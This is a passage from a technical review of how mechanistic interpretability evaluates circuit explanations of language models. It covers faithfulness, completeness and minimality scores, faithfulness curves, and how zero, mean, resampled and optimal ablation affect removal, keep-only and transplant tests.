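A sum above 1 means there is redundancy, because the separate effects of the set and the rest add up to more than their combined effect. The sum is 2 when either of two components can produce the whole effect alone and having both adds nothing. A sum below 1 means the components depend on each other, and it falls to 0 when two components produce the effect only together. For A and B in the example, the sum is 0.9 + 0.4 = 1.3. The extra 0.3 comes from the 3 points that C adds when A is missing.

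The sum only detects interactions between the chosen set and the rest. For the set of A and C, the shares are 0.7 and 0.3, which add up to 1 because the two components that affect each other are on the same side. Redundancy in one place can also cancel out mutual dependence in another. A sum of 1 is therefore weak evidence that a mechanism is additive, but a sum far from 1 is good evidence that it isn't.

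Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, describe the same three relations as logic gates: OR for redundant inputs, AND for inputs that work only together, and ADDER for inputs whose effects add up. They ran two searches over the connections between components in GPT-2 Small. One kept connections whose removal changed the output. The other worked on altered inputs and kept connections whose restoration changed the output. They labelled a connection AND if only the removal search found it, OR if only the restoration search did, and ADDER if both did. Then they removed one or two connections into the same component and measured how far the model's predictions moved. Removing two connections did about as much damage as removing one for AND gates, and much more for ADDER gates. Removing one connection from an OR gate did little, but the labelling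 nearly guarantees this, since a connection is labelled OR only if the removal search missed it.

Chen and colleagues also derive which connections each test requires. The smallest set that passes the keep-only test contains every AND and ADDER connection, but only one from each OR gate, since one is enough to keep the gate working. The smallest set that passes the removal test contains every OR and ADDER connection, but only one from each AND gate, since removing one is enough to break the gate. The smallest set for one test can therefore fail the other.

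Which OR connection is kept is also arbitrary. Chen and colleagues reran three search methods with 30 random seeds each. For one method, on circuits of 5,000 connections, the results of the removal search differed from one another by about 510 more connections, on average, than the results of a search that combined removal and restoration.

Marks and colleagues' results include a likely case of mutual need. For one type of sentence, they describe a set of 86 nodes (sparse features and some reconstruction errors) with a faithfulness of only 0.21. They also report that ablating a few nodes from their circuits leaves the model unable to choose the right verb form. If that holds for this set too, the share of performance the set keeps on its own and the share left after removing it add up to about 0.2, and the 86 nodes must depend heavily on nodes outside the set.

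### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

The names of the three standard criteria come from Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild* (a different group from the one that studied emotions). They traced how GPT-2 Small completes the sentence about Mary, John and the bottle of milk, and proposed a circuit of 26 attention heads. Their $F$ is the average amount by which the model's logit for the right name exceeds its logit for the wrong one. The criteria for a set $S$ are:

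- **Faithfulness:** $|F(M) - F(S)|$ is small.
- **Completeness:** for every subset $K \subseteq S$, $|F(S \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$ is small.
- **Minimality:** for every component $v$ in $S$, there is some subset $K \subseteq S \setminus \{v\}$ for which $|F(S \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(S \setminus K)|$ is large.

(The paper's main text misprints the minimality formula; the correct version appears under its plot of the scores.)

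Faithfulness here is a plain difference, so 0 is best. In the example, the set {A, B} has a faithfulness of |10 − 9| = 1.

Completeness requires the set and the model to stay similar when both suffer the same damage. One removes some of the set's own members, $K$, from the set and from the model, and compares what is left. For A and B there are four choices of $K$:

| Removed from both ($K$) | What the set has left | What the model has left | Gap |
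|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 9 | 10 | 1 |
| A | 3 | 7 | 4 |
| B | 6 | 7 | 1 |
| A and B | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Without A, the set falls to 3 while the model falls only to 7, because the model still has C. This gap of 4 out of 10 shows that the set is missing something important, which could not be seen from its faithfulness of 0.9.

The first row is the faithfulness gap again. Niels and Iván object to this overlap in *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* because a set with poor faithfulness automatically gets poor completeness, so the second score adds no information about what is wrong. The last row is the removal test, since it compares $F(M \setminus S)$ with $F(\varnothing)$. Completeness in this sense therefore includes both tests as special cases, along with the cases between them.

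The minimality criterion is meant to keep unnecessary components out of the set. The largest change from removing A is 6 and from removing B is 3, so both belong. If C is added, its minimality score depends on the choice of $K$. Removing C changes the contrast by 1 when nothing else has been removed and by 4 when A has already been removed. The criterion requires only one $K$ that gives a large change, so C qualifies even though its attribution score is the lowest of the three.

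Wang and colleagues' circuit of 26 attention heads did well on faithfulness. The full model's logit for the right name was 3.56 higher than for the wrong name, and the circuit came within 0.46 of that difference, which they describe as 87% of the model's performance. They measured this with every MLP running, because they ablated only attention heads. When they separately knocked out all the MLPs after the first layer, the wrong name's logit was higher by 1.1. So the 26 heads can do most of the task given a full set of working MLPs, which is a weaker result than doing it alone. The same limit applies to any keep-only test that exempts part of the model from ablation.

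For completeness, checking every subset was out of the question. A set of $n$ components has $2^n$ subsets, which for 26 heads is about 67 million, and each needs two measurements over a dataset. For the 190 or so features that Palit and colleagues linked to toxicity in Gemma, the number would have 58 digits. Wang and colleagues instead sampled $K$ in three ways:

- They drew subsets at random.
- They removed whole classes of heads with the same function, such as all the heads that copy the right name to the output.
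- They ran a greedy search, which builds $K$ one head at a time. At each step it draws ten of the remaining heads at random and adds the one whose removal has the largest effect.

Random subsets and whole classes gave only small gaps, so the circuit looked complete on those tests. The greedy search found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original effect. The sets behind these gaps mixed heads from several classes, and Wang and colleagues could not say what the circuit was missing. Any sampled gap is a lower bound on the worst one, so sampling can show that a set is incomplete but not that it is complete. Whether a circuit passes also depends on how thoroughly researchers search for large gaps.

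For comparison, they built a naive circuit that left out two groups of heads: those that take over when the main name-copying heads fail, and those that make the right answer less likely. Its faithfulness gap was only 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the full circuit, so faithfulness alone would have ranked it higher even though it describes the mechanism less well. But under random removals, the model held up much better than the naive circuit did, which showed that the circuit was missing heads.

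Every head in the main circuit passed the minimality test, meaning that for each head some $K$ gave a change of at least 1% of the model's logit difference. This threshold is low, and a few heads were only just above it.

The result of the minimality test also depends on how finely one divides the model. Niels and Iván describe a model in which one node does the whole task while two others always output +1 and −1, which cancel. Removing either of the two ruins the output, so each counts as necessary, and the set of all three nodes is faithful, complete and minimal. Yet the first node alone also meets all three criteria, and if the two constant nodes are merged into one, the merged node fails the minimality test. This matters for probes because researchers rank heads, neurons and sparse features, which divide the same model very differently. Niels and Iván suggest testing the removal of whole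 groups instead of single nodes, but then there are again too many subsets to test.

### Two other scores called completeness

Marks and colleagues use "completeness" for a much simpler score, $f(M \setminus S)$, which is the share of the effect that survives after removing the set $S$. This is the removal test, and it requires one measurement instead of millions. The best value is 0, so a set with "high completeness" in this sense is a bad one. A and B score 0.4.

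This version is now the more common one. Chen and colleagues prefer it because Wang and colleagues' score is unreliable when too few subsets are sampled. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a perfect circuit as one with a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, and adds neurons until a circuit satisfies both metrics. The simpler score misses some failures. In the example, it equals the last row of the table of gaps divided by 10, so it doesn't measure what happens after partial damage.

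In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report both shares for sets of every size. They ranked the MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B by their estimated influence on the choice between two verb forms, using 300 pairs of sentences, and tested the top-ranked neurons on 40 new pairs. With about 200 neurons, faithfulness was close to 1 and the share left after removal was close to 0. Marks and colleagues needed around 1,500 neurons to explain half of a similar effect in a far smaller model, but they counted each coordinate of a sublayer's output vector as a neuron. Arora and colleagues counted the MLP's hidden units, each with its own activation, and found that this change alone made circuits about a hundred times smaller.

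This ranking clearly passes both tests, so high-scoring components do not always fail them. However, the conditions were favourable. The task was to choose between two words in short template sentences, and the best results came from a gradient-based score that, unlike a dot product with a concept direction, includes a neuron's effects through later components.

Attribution graphs have a completeness score of their own, and it involves no ablation. Besides features, these graphs contain error nodes, which stand for whatever the features fail to reconstruct. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, wanted to know how much of a graph's influence passes through features instead of error nodes. Their score amounts to

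$$\text{graph completeness} = \frac{\sum_i w_i r_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

where $w_i$ is the influence of node $i$ on the output along all paths, and $r_i$ is the share of that node's input that comes from features. Here 1 is best. A companion measure, the replacement score, is stricter. It counts the share of influence that travels all the way from the input tokens to the output through features.

One example graph, built with ten million cross-layer features, had a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. Researchers can also use the score to judge a trimmed graph by counting the deleted nodes as errors. On one prompt, a graph of 236 nodes scored 0.87 and one of 55 nodes scored 0.70. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) applies the same idea to a chosen group of features, giving credit only for inputs from that group.

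A high score on this measure means that the graph accounts for most of the calculated influence. Ablating those features may still affect the model differently than the graph predicts. Ameisen and colleagues tested how well the calculated influence of one feature on another predicts the effect of an ablation and found a rank correlation of 0.72, which is good but well short of perfect.

| Score called "completeness" | What it measures | Best value | Value for A and B |
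|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Largest gap between the set and the model after the same removals | 0 | 4 (out of 10) |
| Marks and colleagues | Share of the effect left after removing the set | 0 | 0.4 |
| Ameisen and colleagues | Share of influence in a graph that comes from known features | 1 | needs a graph |

### Faithfulness curves

All these scores depend on how many components the researcher puts in the set. The full model always has a faithfulness of 1, so almost any ranking looks good if the set is large enough. Researchers therefore usually test sets of many sizes and plot a faithfulness curve, which shows $f$ against the share of components kept. Marks et al. and Arora et al. also plot the share of the effect that remains after the set is removed, which should fall as quickly as the first curve rises.

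In the example, adding components in the order A, B, C gives a curve through 0, 0.6, 0.9 and 1. The reverse order gives 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1. The better ranking has the higher curve, so the area under the curve can summarize a ranking in one number. Joining the points with straight lines gives an area of 0.67 for the first order and 0.53 for the second.

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, turned this into a standard. MIB, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, compares methods for finding circuits on four tasks and several models. Most of its circuits consist of edges, meaning connections through which one component reads what another has written. If $S_k$ is the circuit that a method finds when it may keep a share $k$ of the edges, the two summary scores are

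$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(S_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 \lvert 1 - f(S_k)\rvert\,dk$$

CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is the area under the curve, and higher is better. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, is the area between the curve and the line at 1, and lower is better. The benchmark measures $f$ at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and joins the points with straight lines. To compare circuits of different kinds, it counts a whole component as all of its outgoing edges, and part of a component as the same fraction of those edges.

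As long as the curve never rises above 1, CMD is 1 minus CPR, and the two scores rank methods identically. They can rank methods differently when some components work against the effect. If the example also includes a component D that always writes −2, the total is 8. Ranking by signed contribution then gives the order A, B, C, D and a curve through 0.75, 1.125, 1.25 and 1. Ranking by absolute size gives A, B, D, C and a curve through 0.75, 1.125, 0.875 and 1.

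| Ranking | CPR (higher is better) | CMD (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| By signed contribution | 0.91 | 0.28 |
| By size, ignoring sign | 0.81 | 0.25 |

Each ranking does better on one score. Mueller and colleagues argue that the scores serve different goals that earlier work had mixed together. CPR measures how well a method finds components that promote the effect, while CMD measures how closely the chosen components reproduce the model's behaviour, including the parts that hold the effect back. The *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which reports on a competition that used the benchmark, adopts the same division. For a concept direction, CMD is suited to finding what sets the class contrast at its actual value, and CPR to finding components that increase it.

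*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) criticizes CMD because a method that correctly identifies strong negative components adds them to the circuit early, which lowers $f$ and worsens the score. The criticism is fair for small circuits, where $f$ is usually below 1 and adding any negative component widens the gap between $f$ and 1. When $f$ is above 1, as in the example, adding a negative component narrows that gap.

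Both areas also give little weight to small circuits. The horizontal axis is linear, so circuits that keep less than a tenth of the edges make up only a tenth of the area, although these are the circuits a person might be able to understand. The scores for random circuits show how coarse the scale is. Their CMD was between 0.68 and 0.75 across the benchmark's models and tasks. With the benchmark's ten sizes, a circuit that recovers nothing until it has more than half of the edges, and everything when it has them all, scores exactly 0.75. If the effects of edges simply added up, random circuits would recover about half of the total effect with half of the edges and score around 0.5. Random circuits therefore seem to recover almost nothing at any size up to one half, which suggests that the edges depend heavily on one another.

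The best method overall, a gradient estimate averaged over several steps between two inputs, had a CMD between 0.00 and 0.22. Measuring each edge's effect exactly, by replacing its value and running the model again, was not reliably better. On the sentences about Mary and John, its CMD was 0.02 for GPT-2 Small but 0.49 for Qwen-2.5 0.5B. In a model that Mueller and colleagues had trained to contain a known circuit, exact measurement identified the right edges less well than a random ranking did (0.28 against 0.44, where 1 is perfect). They suggest that they may have used too few examples, since the exact method is slow. They also point out that measuring edges one at a time may not predict the effect of removing many at once, which is the problem that A, B and C show on a small scale.

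### Scores above 1 and below 0

Faithfulness can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. It rises above 1 when ablation removes components that were reducing the effect. In the example with D, keeping only A, B and C gives 10 out of 8, or 1.25. Wang and colleagues found a real case. Two heads in their circuit reduce its preference for the right name, and without them the circuit favoured that name by 4.07 logits, more than the full model's 3.56.

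Faithfulness is negative when the kept components on their own push in the wrong direction. For example, keeping only D gives −0.25. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports many negative scores for GPT-2 circuits that keep 5% of the edges. On a version of the name task with three people, one such circuit scored −0.85 on the kind of sentence used to find it, much worse than the score of 0 from ablating every edge.

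A score $f$ above 1 is no better than a score of 1, because the set then misrepresents the model by leaving out the opposing parts. *Query Circuits* (2025) takes the distance $|1 - f|$, clips it and reverses it, so that falling short and overshooting count equally against a circuit. This makes results easier to compare but hides whether the circuit fell short or overshot, so the unclipped $f$ is worth reporting too.

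Averages can hide both problems. If a set scores 1.5 on half of the inputs and 0.5 on the other half, its average is a perfect 1, although it matches the model on none of them. In the benchmark's CPR, an overshoot at one circuit size can also offset a shortfall at another. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* reports a circuit found using sentences that name the recipient first ("Mary and John … John gave … to Mary"). It scored −0.12 on those sentences and 0.20 on sentences with the first two names swapped. The circuit weakly hinders the right answer in the first word order and helps in the second, but its average of 0.04 would make it seem to do nothing.

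The class contrast is especially prone to this problem because it is a difference between two averages and does not exist for a single prompt. Matched data helps because, if each toxic sentence has a detoxified version, one can calculate the difference in probe score for every pair before and after the ablation. Plotting these differences is safer than dividing each by its value in the intact model, because a pair with almost no initial contrast can produce a very large positive or negative ratio.

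## What replaces a removed component

To ablate a component, the researcher has to choose a vector to replace what it writes to the residual stream, even if that vector is all zeros. Later layers still read the stream, so this choice can change the results of both the necessity and sufficiency tests.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways a replacement can harm a model. It can delete information about the input that the original write carried, or it can add false information, which they call spoofing. A spoofed write may make the model process the input as if it were a different one. It may also contradict what other components have written, producing activations that never occurred in training. Researchers usually want a removal test to measure only deletion, so any damage from spoofing makes the component look more important than it is.

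### Four kinds of replacement

In an invented example, a head H writes 6 along the toxicity direction on toxic prompts and 2 on harmless ones. A later neuron N adds H's write to a second toxicity signal, which is perpendicular to that direction and equals 3 on toxic prompts and 0 on harmless ones. N writes any excess of this sum over 6 along the toxicity direction, so in the intact model it writes 3 on toxic prompts and nothing on harmless ones.

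The table shows the effect of replacing H's write, given equal numbers of toxic and harmless prompts. The last column is the average squared change in the probe score.

| What replaces H's write | Score, toxic | Score, harmless | Class contrast | Squared change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (intact model) | 9 | 2 | 7 | 0 |
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 0 | 42.5 |
| The mean, 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 10 |
| H's write on a random prompt | 5.5 | 4 | 1.5 | 16.25 |
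| H's write on a matched prompt of the other class | 2 | 6 | −4 | 32.5 |
| The least harmful constant, 5.2 | 7.4 | 5.2 | 2.2 | 6.4 |

**Zero ablation** deletes everything H writes, including the constant 2 that it writes on every prompt. That constant carries no information about toxicity, but it helps N reach its threshold. Without it, N writes nothing and the contrast falls to 0, so H seems responsible for all 7 points, although its own attribution score is 4. Zero is also outside H's normal range, but it is a more natural choice for sparse features, since most of them are inactive on most inputs. Zeroing a head is also easy to get wrong in code, because an obvious implementation zeroes the output after the layer has mixed its heads (*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026)).

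**Mean ablation** replaces the component's write with its average over a reference dataset, often with a separate average for each token position. This removes only the information that varies across the dataset. If every sentence in the dataset ends just before a name, the information that a name comes next remains. H's mean write of 4 is within its range, but H never writes that value. Similarly, an average of many vectors may not match any vector the model ever produces.

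**Resampling** copies the component's write from a run on another input. The main argument for it, which Mueller and colleagues note, is that the component only takes values it would really produce. But those values carry information about the wrong input. In the example, half of the harmless prompts receive a value of 6 from a toxic prompt. When researchers resample several components, they must also choose whether to take all the values from the same donor input. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* tries both options. A shared donor keeps the replaced writes consistent with one another, while separate donors combine values from unrelated inputs.

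Many researchers take the replacement from a matched donor, such as the detoxified version of the same sentence. The donor shares the original's topic and most of its wording, so the replacement conflicts less with the activations left in place. Li and Janson do not count this as total ablation, because the replacement still depends on the input and may carry useful information about it.

Matched donors also complicate the class contrast. If each toxic prompt receives its harmless partner's write and vice versa, H contributes −4 instead of 0. The contrast falls from 7 to −4, so H appears to account for 11 points of a 7-point contrast. Swapping every candidate component in this way reverses the contrast completely if paired prompts end in the same token, so $F(\varnothing) = -F(M)$. A set that preserves no contrast would then have a faithfulness of 0.5. Altering only the runs on toxic prompts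 fixes this by bringing $F(\varnothing)$ back to 0.

**Optimal ablation**, which Li and Janson introduced, uses the constant that does the least damage:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a\; \operatorname{mean}_x\, \mathcal{L}\big(y_a(x),\, y(x)\big)$$

Here $y(x)$ is the intact model's output, $y_a(x)$ is the output when the component always writes $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the difference between them. Li and Janson find $a^*$ by gradient descent, usually starting from the mean. No replacement that is independent of the input can do less damage on average than $a^*$, because a random replacement's expected damage is the average of the damage done by the constants it can equal, and none of them does less damage than $a^*$.

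For a probe, $\mathcal{L}$ can be the squared change in the probe score. With this loss, the best constant along the direction would be the mean if no later component reacted to H. In the example, a constant of 5.2 does less damage than 4 because N keeps writing more on toxic prompts.

Li and Janson compared the replacements on GPT-2 Small's completions of the sentences about Mary and John, ablating one head or MLP at a time and measuring how far the model's predictions moved. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as random resampling and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. By their definitions, most of the effect measured with these older methods was spoofing. Matched resampling, which swapped in different names, came closest to optimal ablation, which did 88.9% as much damage. The two methods also ranked components similarly, with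 a rank correlation of 0.91 (against 0.59 between zero ablation and matched resampling). So matched pairs may be good enough for ablating single components, and optimal ablation is most useful where no such pairs exist.

Li and Janson acknowledge that the constant fitted in optimal ablation may activate mechanisms that the model did not previously use for the task. They think this is unlikely for complex tasks, because a model with many dormant mechanisms would be wasting capacity. But the name task has heads that take over when the main name-copying heads fail, so the model has some spare capacity.

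### The reference dataset for a concept

The mean depends on how common the concept is in the reference dataset. If 90% of the prompts are toxic, H's mean write is $0.9 \times 6 + 0.1 \times 2 = 5.6$. Replacing H's write with this mean on a toxic prompt lowers the write by only 0.4, and the probe score falls from 9 to 8.2. With a balanced dataset, the write falls by 2 and the score falls to 5. If all the prompts in the dataset are toxic, the mean is 6 and the ablation changes nothing on the toxic prompts in the example. H would then appear unimportant in a removal test on the raw score.

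The class contrast gives some protection because the constant's direct effect cancels. But N's output still depends on the constant, so the contrast that remains after ablation is 2.6 with the 90% toxic dataset and 1 with the balanced one. There is no protection if a researcher gives each class its own mean, because H's full contrast of 4 then remains.

Averaging the two class means with equal weight solves the problem of imbalance. Toxicity is rare in ordinary text, so a mean over such text gives a different test. If 1% of the text is toxic, H's mean is 2.04, almost exactly its value on harmless prompts. The test then measures what happens when H gives roughly its harmless output on every prompt, and in the example no contrast remains.

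### The whole write or only its part along the direction

Any write can be split into a part along the concept direction and a perpendicular part:

$$w_c = (d \cdot w_c)\,d + w_c^{\perp}$$

One can replace the whole write, or keep $w_c^{\perp}$ and replace only the number $d \cdot w_c$ with zero or with its mean.

Suppose a head writes 3 along the direction and 4 perpendicular to it on toxic prompts, and nothing on harmless ones. A later neuron reads the perpendicular part and writes 2, half that amount, along the direction, which brings the contrast to 5. Removing only the part the head writes along the direction reduces the contrast to 2. Removing everything the head writes reduces it to 0, because the neuron's contribution also depends on the head.

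Ranking components by $d \cdot w_c$ considers only the part of each write along the direction, so removing only that part tests the ranking. This removal can still have indirect effects, because later components may read that part too. Testing whether a head makes toxicity detectable requires removing its whole write, but this can make an irrelevant head look relevant. For example, a head that writes almost nothing along the direction may supply grammatical information that every later layer uses, and removing it could disturb the probe score even though the head has no particular connection with toxicity.

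*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* offers some evidence of how well attribution predicts the effect of zeroing, although its direction is the difference between two answer tokens' output vectors instead of a probe. For 500 sampled sets of heads in each of four conditions in Pythia-410M, the summed attribution contrasts had correlations of 0.84 to 0.92 with the actual effects of zeroing the heads' whole writes. Attribution was therefore a good guide to which sets mattered most, but its prediction for any particular set could still be well off, because a correlation does not limit individual errors.

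### How much the choice affects faithfulness

The main evidence comes from Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), who reviewed seven earlier studies in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* and found that no two used the same ablation procedure. They then repeated the keep-only test of the published circuit for the sentences about Mary and John, varying how they ablated the rest of GPT-2 Small. The original test, which gave the circuit a score of 87%, had replaced the output of each head outside the circuit with its mean over sentences that used the same templates but three different names, so no name was repeated.

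Miller and colleagues varied four things:

- **Nodes or edges.** Ablating a node changes its write for every later component, while ablating an edge changes it for only one of them. Edge ablation gave substantially higher scores. The circuit's discoverers had specified it as a set of edges but tested it with node ablation.
- **Mean or resampled values.** With a reference set of 100 three-name sentences, resampling gave lower scores than mean ablation. The difference was highly significant for nodes (p = 0.00001) but not significant for edges.
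- **Token positions.** Ablating at every position, instead of only the positions specified by the circuit, consistently lowered the score.
- **Size of the reference dataset.** The score rose steadily as the mean covered more sentences. The original test had used about seven per template.

Some combinations gave scores below 0% or above 100%. Edge ablation at specific token positions, which best matches the original description of the circuit, gave a median well over 100%. Scores also varied widely between sentences, with the middle half of scores spanning up to 50 percentage points.

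The results for resampling and dataset size may share a cause. A mean over a single sentence is the same as a resampled value, and a mean over seven still contains information specific to those seven. As the dataset grows, this information averages out and less false information enters the model. If this is right, the effect of dataset size is mostly an estimation error, which more data would fix. The choice between nodes and edges, by contrast, changes which claim is being tested.

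A second case shows how a replacement can add false information. Pythia-2.8B can complete sentences that state which of three sports an athlete plays. When Miller and colleagues replaced everything with mean values, the model was right about a third of the time, which is chance level. When they resampled from a sentence about an athlete in another sport, it was never right, because the replacement values pointed to that other sport. The published circuit for this task also scored 0% under resampling. This does not refute the researchers who found the circuit, because they were only trying to locate where the model recalls the fact.

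Miller and colleagues also studied tiny transformers compiled from known programs, so the correct circuit is known. In one, a connection carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. The connection is necessary under zero ablation, which destroys this information, but not under resampling, which replaces it with an identical copy. Earlier researchers had tested three circuit-finding methods based on resampling against the correct circuit for zero ablation, and all three seemed to make mistakes. All three were perfect when measured against the correct circuit for resampling. Miller and colleagues conclude that a set of prompts defines a best circuit only once the ablation is also specified.

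Mueller and colleagues' benchmark supports this. They searched for circuits with one fast gradient method and three kinds of replacement (matched resampling, means and optimal constants), then tested all the circuits with matched resampling. For the name task in GPT-2 Small, the distance between circuit and model (CMD, where 0 is best) was 0.03 when the search also used matched resampling, 0.29 with means and 0.30 with optimal constants. In Qwen-2.5 0.5B, the three distances were much closer, at 0.15, 0.18 and 0.16. In the model they trained to contain a known circuit, means and optimal constants identified the right edges slightly better than matched resampling (0.78 and 0.77 against 0.73). At least part of the advantage of matched resampling therefore comes from using the same replacement in the search and the test.

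More recent work suggests that removal tests are less sensitive to the replacement value. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) tested both zero and mean ablation on six tasks in five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters. For sets of heads and MLPs, the accuracy losses from the two ablations had a correlation of 0.97. After subtracting the loss from ablating a random set of the same size, one ranking method's circuits accounted for an average of 0.56 of the models' accuracy under zero ablation and 0.59 under mean ablation. The two ablations agreed slightly less for sets of single neurons. In two Llama models, one method's neurons scored 0.48 and 0.49 under zero ablation but 0.39 and 0.36 under mean ablation. Li and Subramani did not repeat these tests with resampled values, so their results limit the scope of Miller and colleagues' finding but do not contradict it.

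*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* adds resampling, on a much narrower task. Its prompts contain different numbers of two symbols, and the effect is how far the counts shift the model's preference between two answer words. It tested fixed sets of heads with eight combinations of replacements for removal and transplant. In the four orderings of the symbols, the least effective removal eliminated 0.81, 0.52, 0.80 and 0.71 of the effect. The heads therefore mattered under every replacement rule, but some rules would have missed the search's target of 0.85.

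The choice of replacement can also affect how components rank. In *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), scores from ablating one head at a time identified GPT-2 Small's backup heads with an area under the curve (where 0.5 is chance) of 0.60 using zeros and 0.75 using means. A ranking that accounted for other ablated heads reached at least 0.94 under all four replacements tested.

### Why the keep-only test suffers more

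GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads. Removing the 26 heads in the circuit for the name task replaces 26 writes, while keeping only those 26 replaces 118, about 4.5 times as many. If every replacement adds an error of the same size, the total error from keeping only the circuit is about 4.5 times the error from removing it when the errors all point the same way, and about 2.1 times when they point in random directions. For a set containing 1% of a model's components, these ratios are 99 and about 10.

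In a removal test on a small set, most later components still read a stream made up largely of normal writes, but in a keep-only test, the chosen components read a stream made up almost entirely of replacements. A low keep-only score can therefore mean either that the set lacks something important or that its components received inputs unlike any they normally process.

Li and Janson's results partly fit this explanation. When they ablated single components, optimal ablation did 11% less damage than matched resampling in the median case. When they kept only 1,000 edges for the name task, the best circuit under optimal ablation did 32% less damage than the best under matched resampling. Optimal ablation's advantage over random resampling also grew, from 82% to 88%, but its advantage over mean ablation shrank slightly, from 67% to 62%. These figures compare a median component with circuits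 that a search had optimised for each replacement, so they are only a rough guide.

Li and Janson also tested the hand-built circuit. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size did 29% less damage than the hand-built one. Under the other methods, circuits with fewer edges did 84 to 85% less. They take this as evidence that spoofing had made a good circuit look bad. Another possible explanation is that an automatic search selects edges that happen to work well with particular replacement values. Both explanations imply that a keep-only score depends heavily on the replacement values.

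Senthil Kumar (2026), in *Circuit Condensation*, found larger differences. He trained small additions to language models so that each behaviour would depend on fewer edges, using matched resampling for every ablated edge. When he switched to mean ablation, his circuits for completing Python documentation scored 0% in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B, although one in Llama-3.2-1B still scored 92%. Training with one kind of replacement may well make a circuit fragile under another, but circuits from the unmodified models were about as sensitive when a similar share of their edges was ablated. Those that still worked after a change of method generally kept most of the model's edges.

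A lenient replacement can also make a poor set of components look good. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that early experiments with activation patching (another name for resampling) easily produced high scores but unsatisfying circuits, while mean ablation led to more complete ones. A stricter rule requires that any value from ordinary text be an acceptable substitute for an irrelevant node's value. This rule was much harder to satisfy than mean ablation.

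If a keep-only test of a concept direction fails, it is useful to repeat it with optimal constants as the replacements. If the class contrast recovers, the chosen components can separate the classes given suitable inputs, and the original replacements caused at least part of the failure. The constants should be fitted on different prompts from those in the final test, because thousands of fitted constants can overfit.

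### Removal in any combination

An ordinary keep-only test ablates everything outside the set at once, so it can miss components that cancel each other out. In Niels and Iván's example, two nodes always output +1 and −1. The remaining node passes the test on its own, but removing just one of the other two ruins the output.

Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, address this by requiring that unneeded parts be removable in any combination. They split the weight matrices of a small language model, with four layers and 67 million parameters, into simple pieces called subcomponents. A second network estimates how important each subcomponent is at each token, as a number $g$ between 0 and 1. They then multiply the subcomponent by a number $m$ with

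$$g \le m \le 1$$

If $g$ is 1, the subcomponent has to stay intact. If $g$ is 0, it can be kept, removed or partially ablated to any degree. The model's predictions should stay nearly the same for every permitted choice of $m$ across all the subcomponents. Every set that includes the important subcomponents must therefore be sufficient, whatever else it contains. In the example, the explanation would have to include both the +1 and the −1 node.

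Since testing every combination is impossible, Braun and colleagues train on both random samples and samples from an adversarial search, which adjusts the values of $m$ to change the model's output as much as possible. Random samples alone can miss the worst cases. With ten cancelling pairs, the largest error comes from removing all ten positive components and keeping all ten negative ones, or the reverse. If each component is independently kept with probability 1/2, each of these two combinations comes up about once in a million draws.

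To test a ranking the same way, one keeps the top-ranked components intact, ablates many different subsets of the others, and records the lowest and highest class contrast. This complements Wang and colleagues' completeness test, which removes different subsets of the chosen set. If the contrast stays close to its intact value even under an adversarial search, this is much stronger evidence of sufficiency than a single keep-only score. A failure is harder to interpret, because the search may have found a combination whose ablation disrupts the model in general and has little to do with the concept.

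## Three different tests that are called sufficiency

The keep-only test is the strict test of sufficiency because the chosen components have to produce the effect with everything else ablated. Many papers that call a set of components sufficient used one of two other tests, which leave the rest of the model running. A transplant test copies the components' outputs from a run on one input into a run on another. An amplification test strengthens the components' outputs and checks whether the concept appears or grows.

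The looser usage also appears in software. *reward-lens* (2026) describes a library for analysing reward models, which score other models' answers. The library offers transplants in both directions, one labelled "sufficiency" and the other "necessity". The "sufficiency" transplant is recommended for finding "which components alone flip the call", but the transplanted components do not act alone, because every other component still runs.

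### What each test changes

In an invented example, head E writes 4 on toxic prompts and 0 on harmless ones, in a direction perpendicular to the concept direction. A later neuron, L, reads that number and writes the same amount along the concept direction, so the class contrast is 4. Another neuron, Z, has output weights along the concept direction but doesn't fire on either kind of prompt. Ablating a component sets its write to 0.

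| Set | Removal: share lost | Keep-only: share kept | Transplant into a harmless run: share restored | Amplification: rise in a harmless prompt's score after adding 4 to each output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| L | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| E and L | 1 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| Z | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Only E and L together pass the keep-only test. Passing this test supports the claim that a set of components can compute the concept from the input when the outputs of all other components are held constant.

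L alone passes the transplant test, although it cannot detect toxicity by itself, because E had already detected it in the toxic run and L's copied output contains the result. A successful transplant therefore supports only the weaker claim that the set's outputs carry the difference between the two inputs in a form that affects the endpoint.

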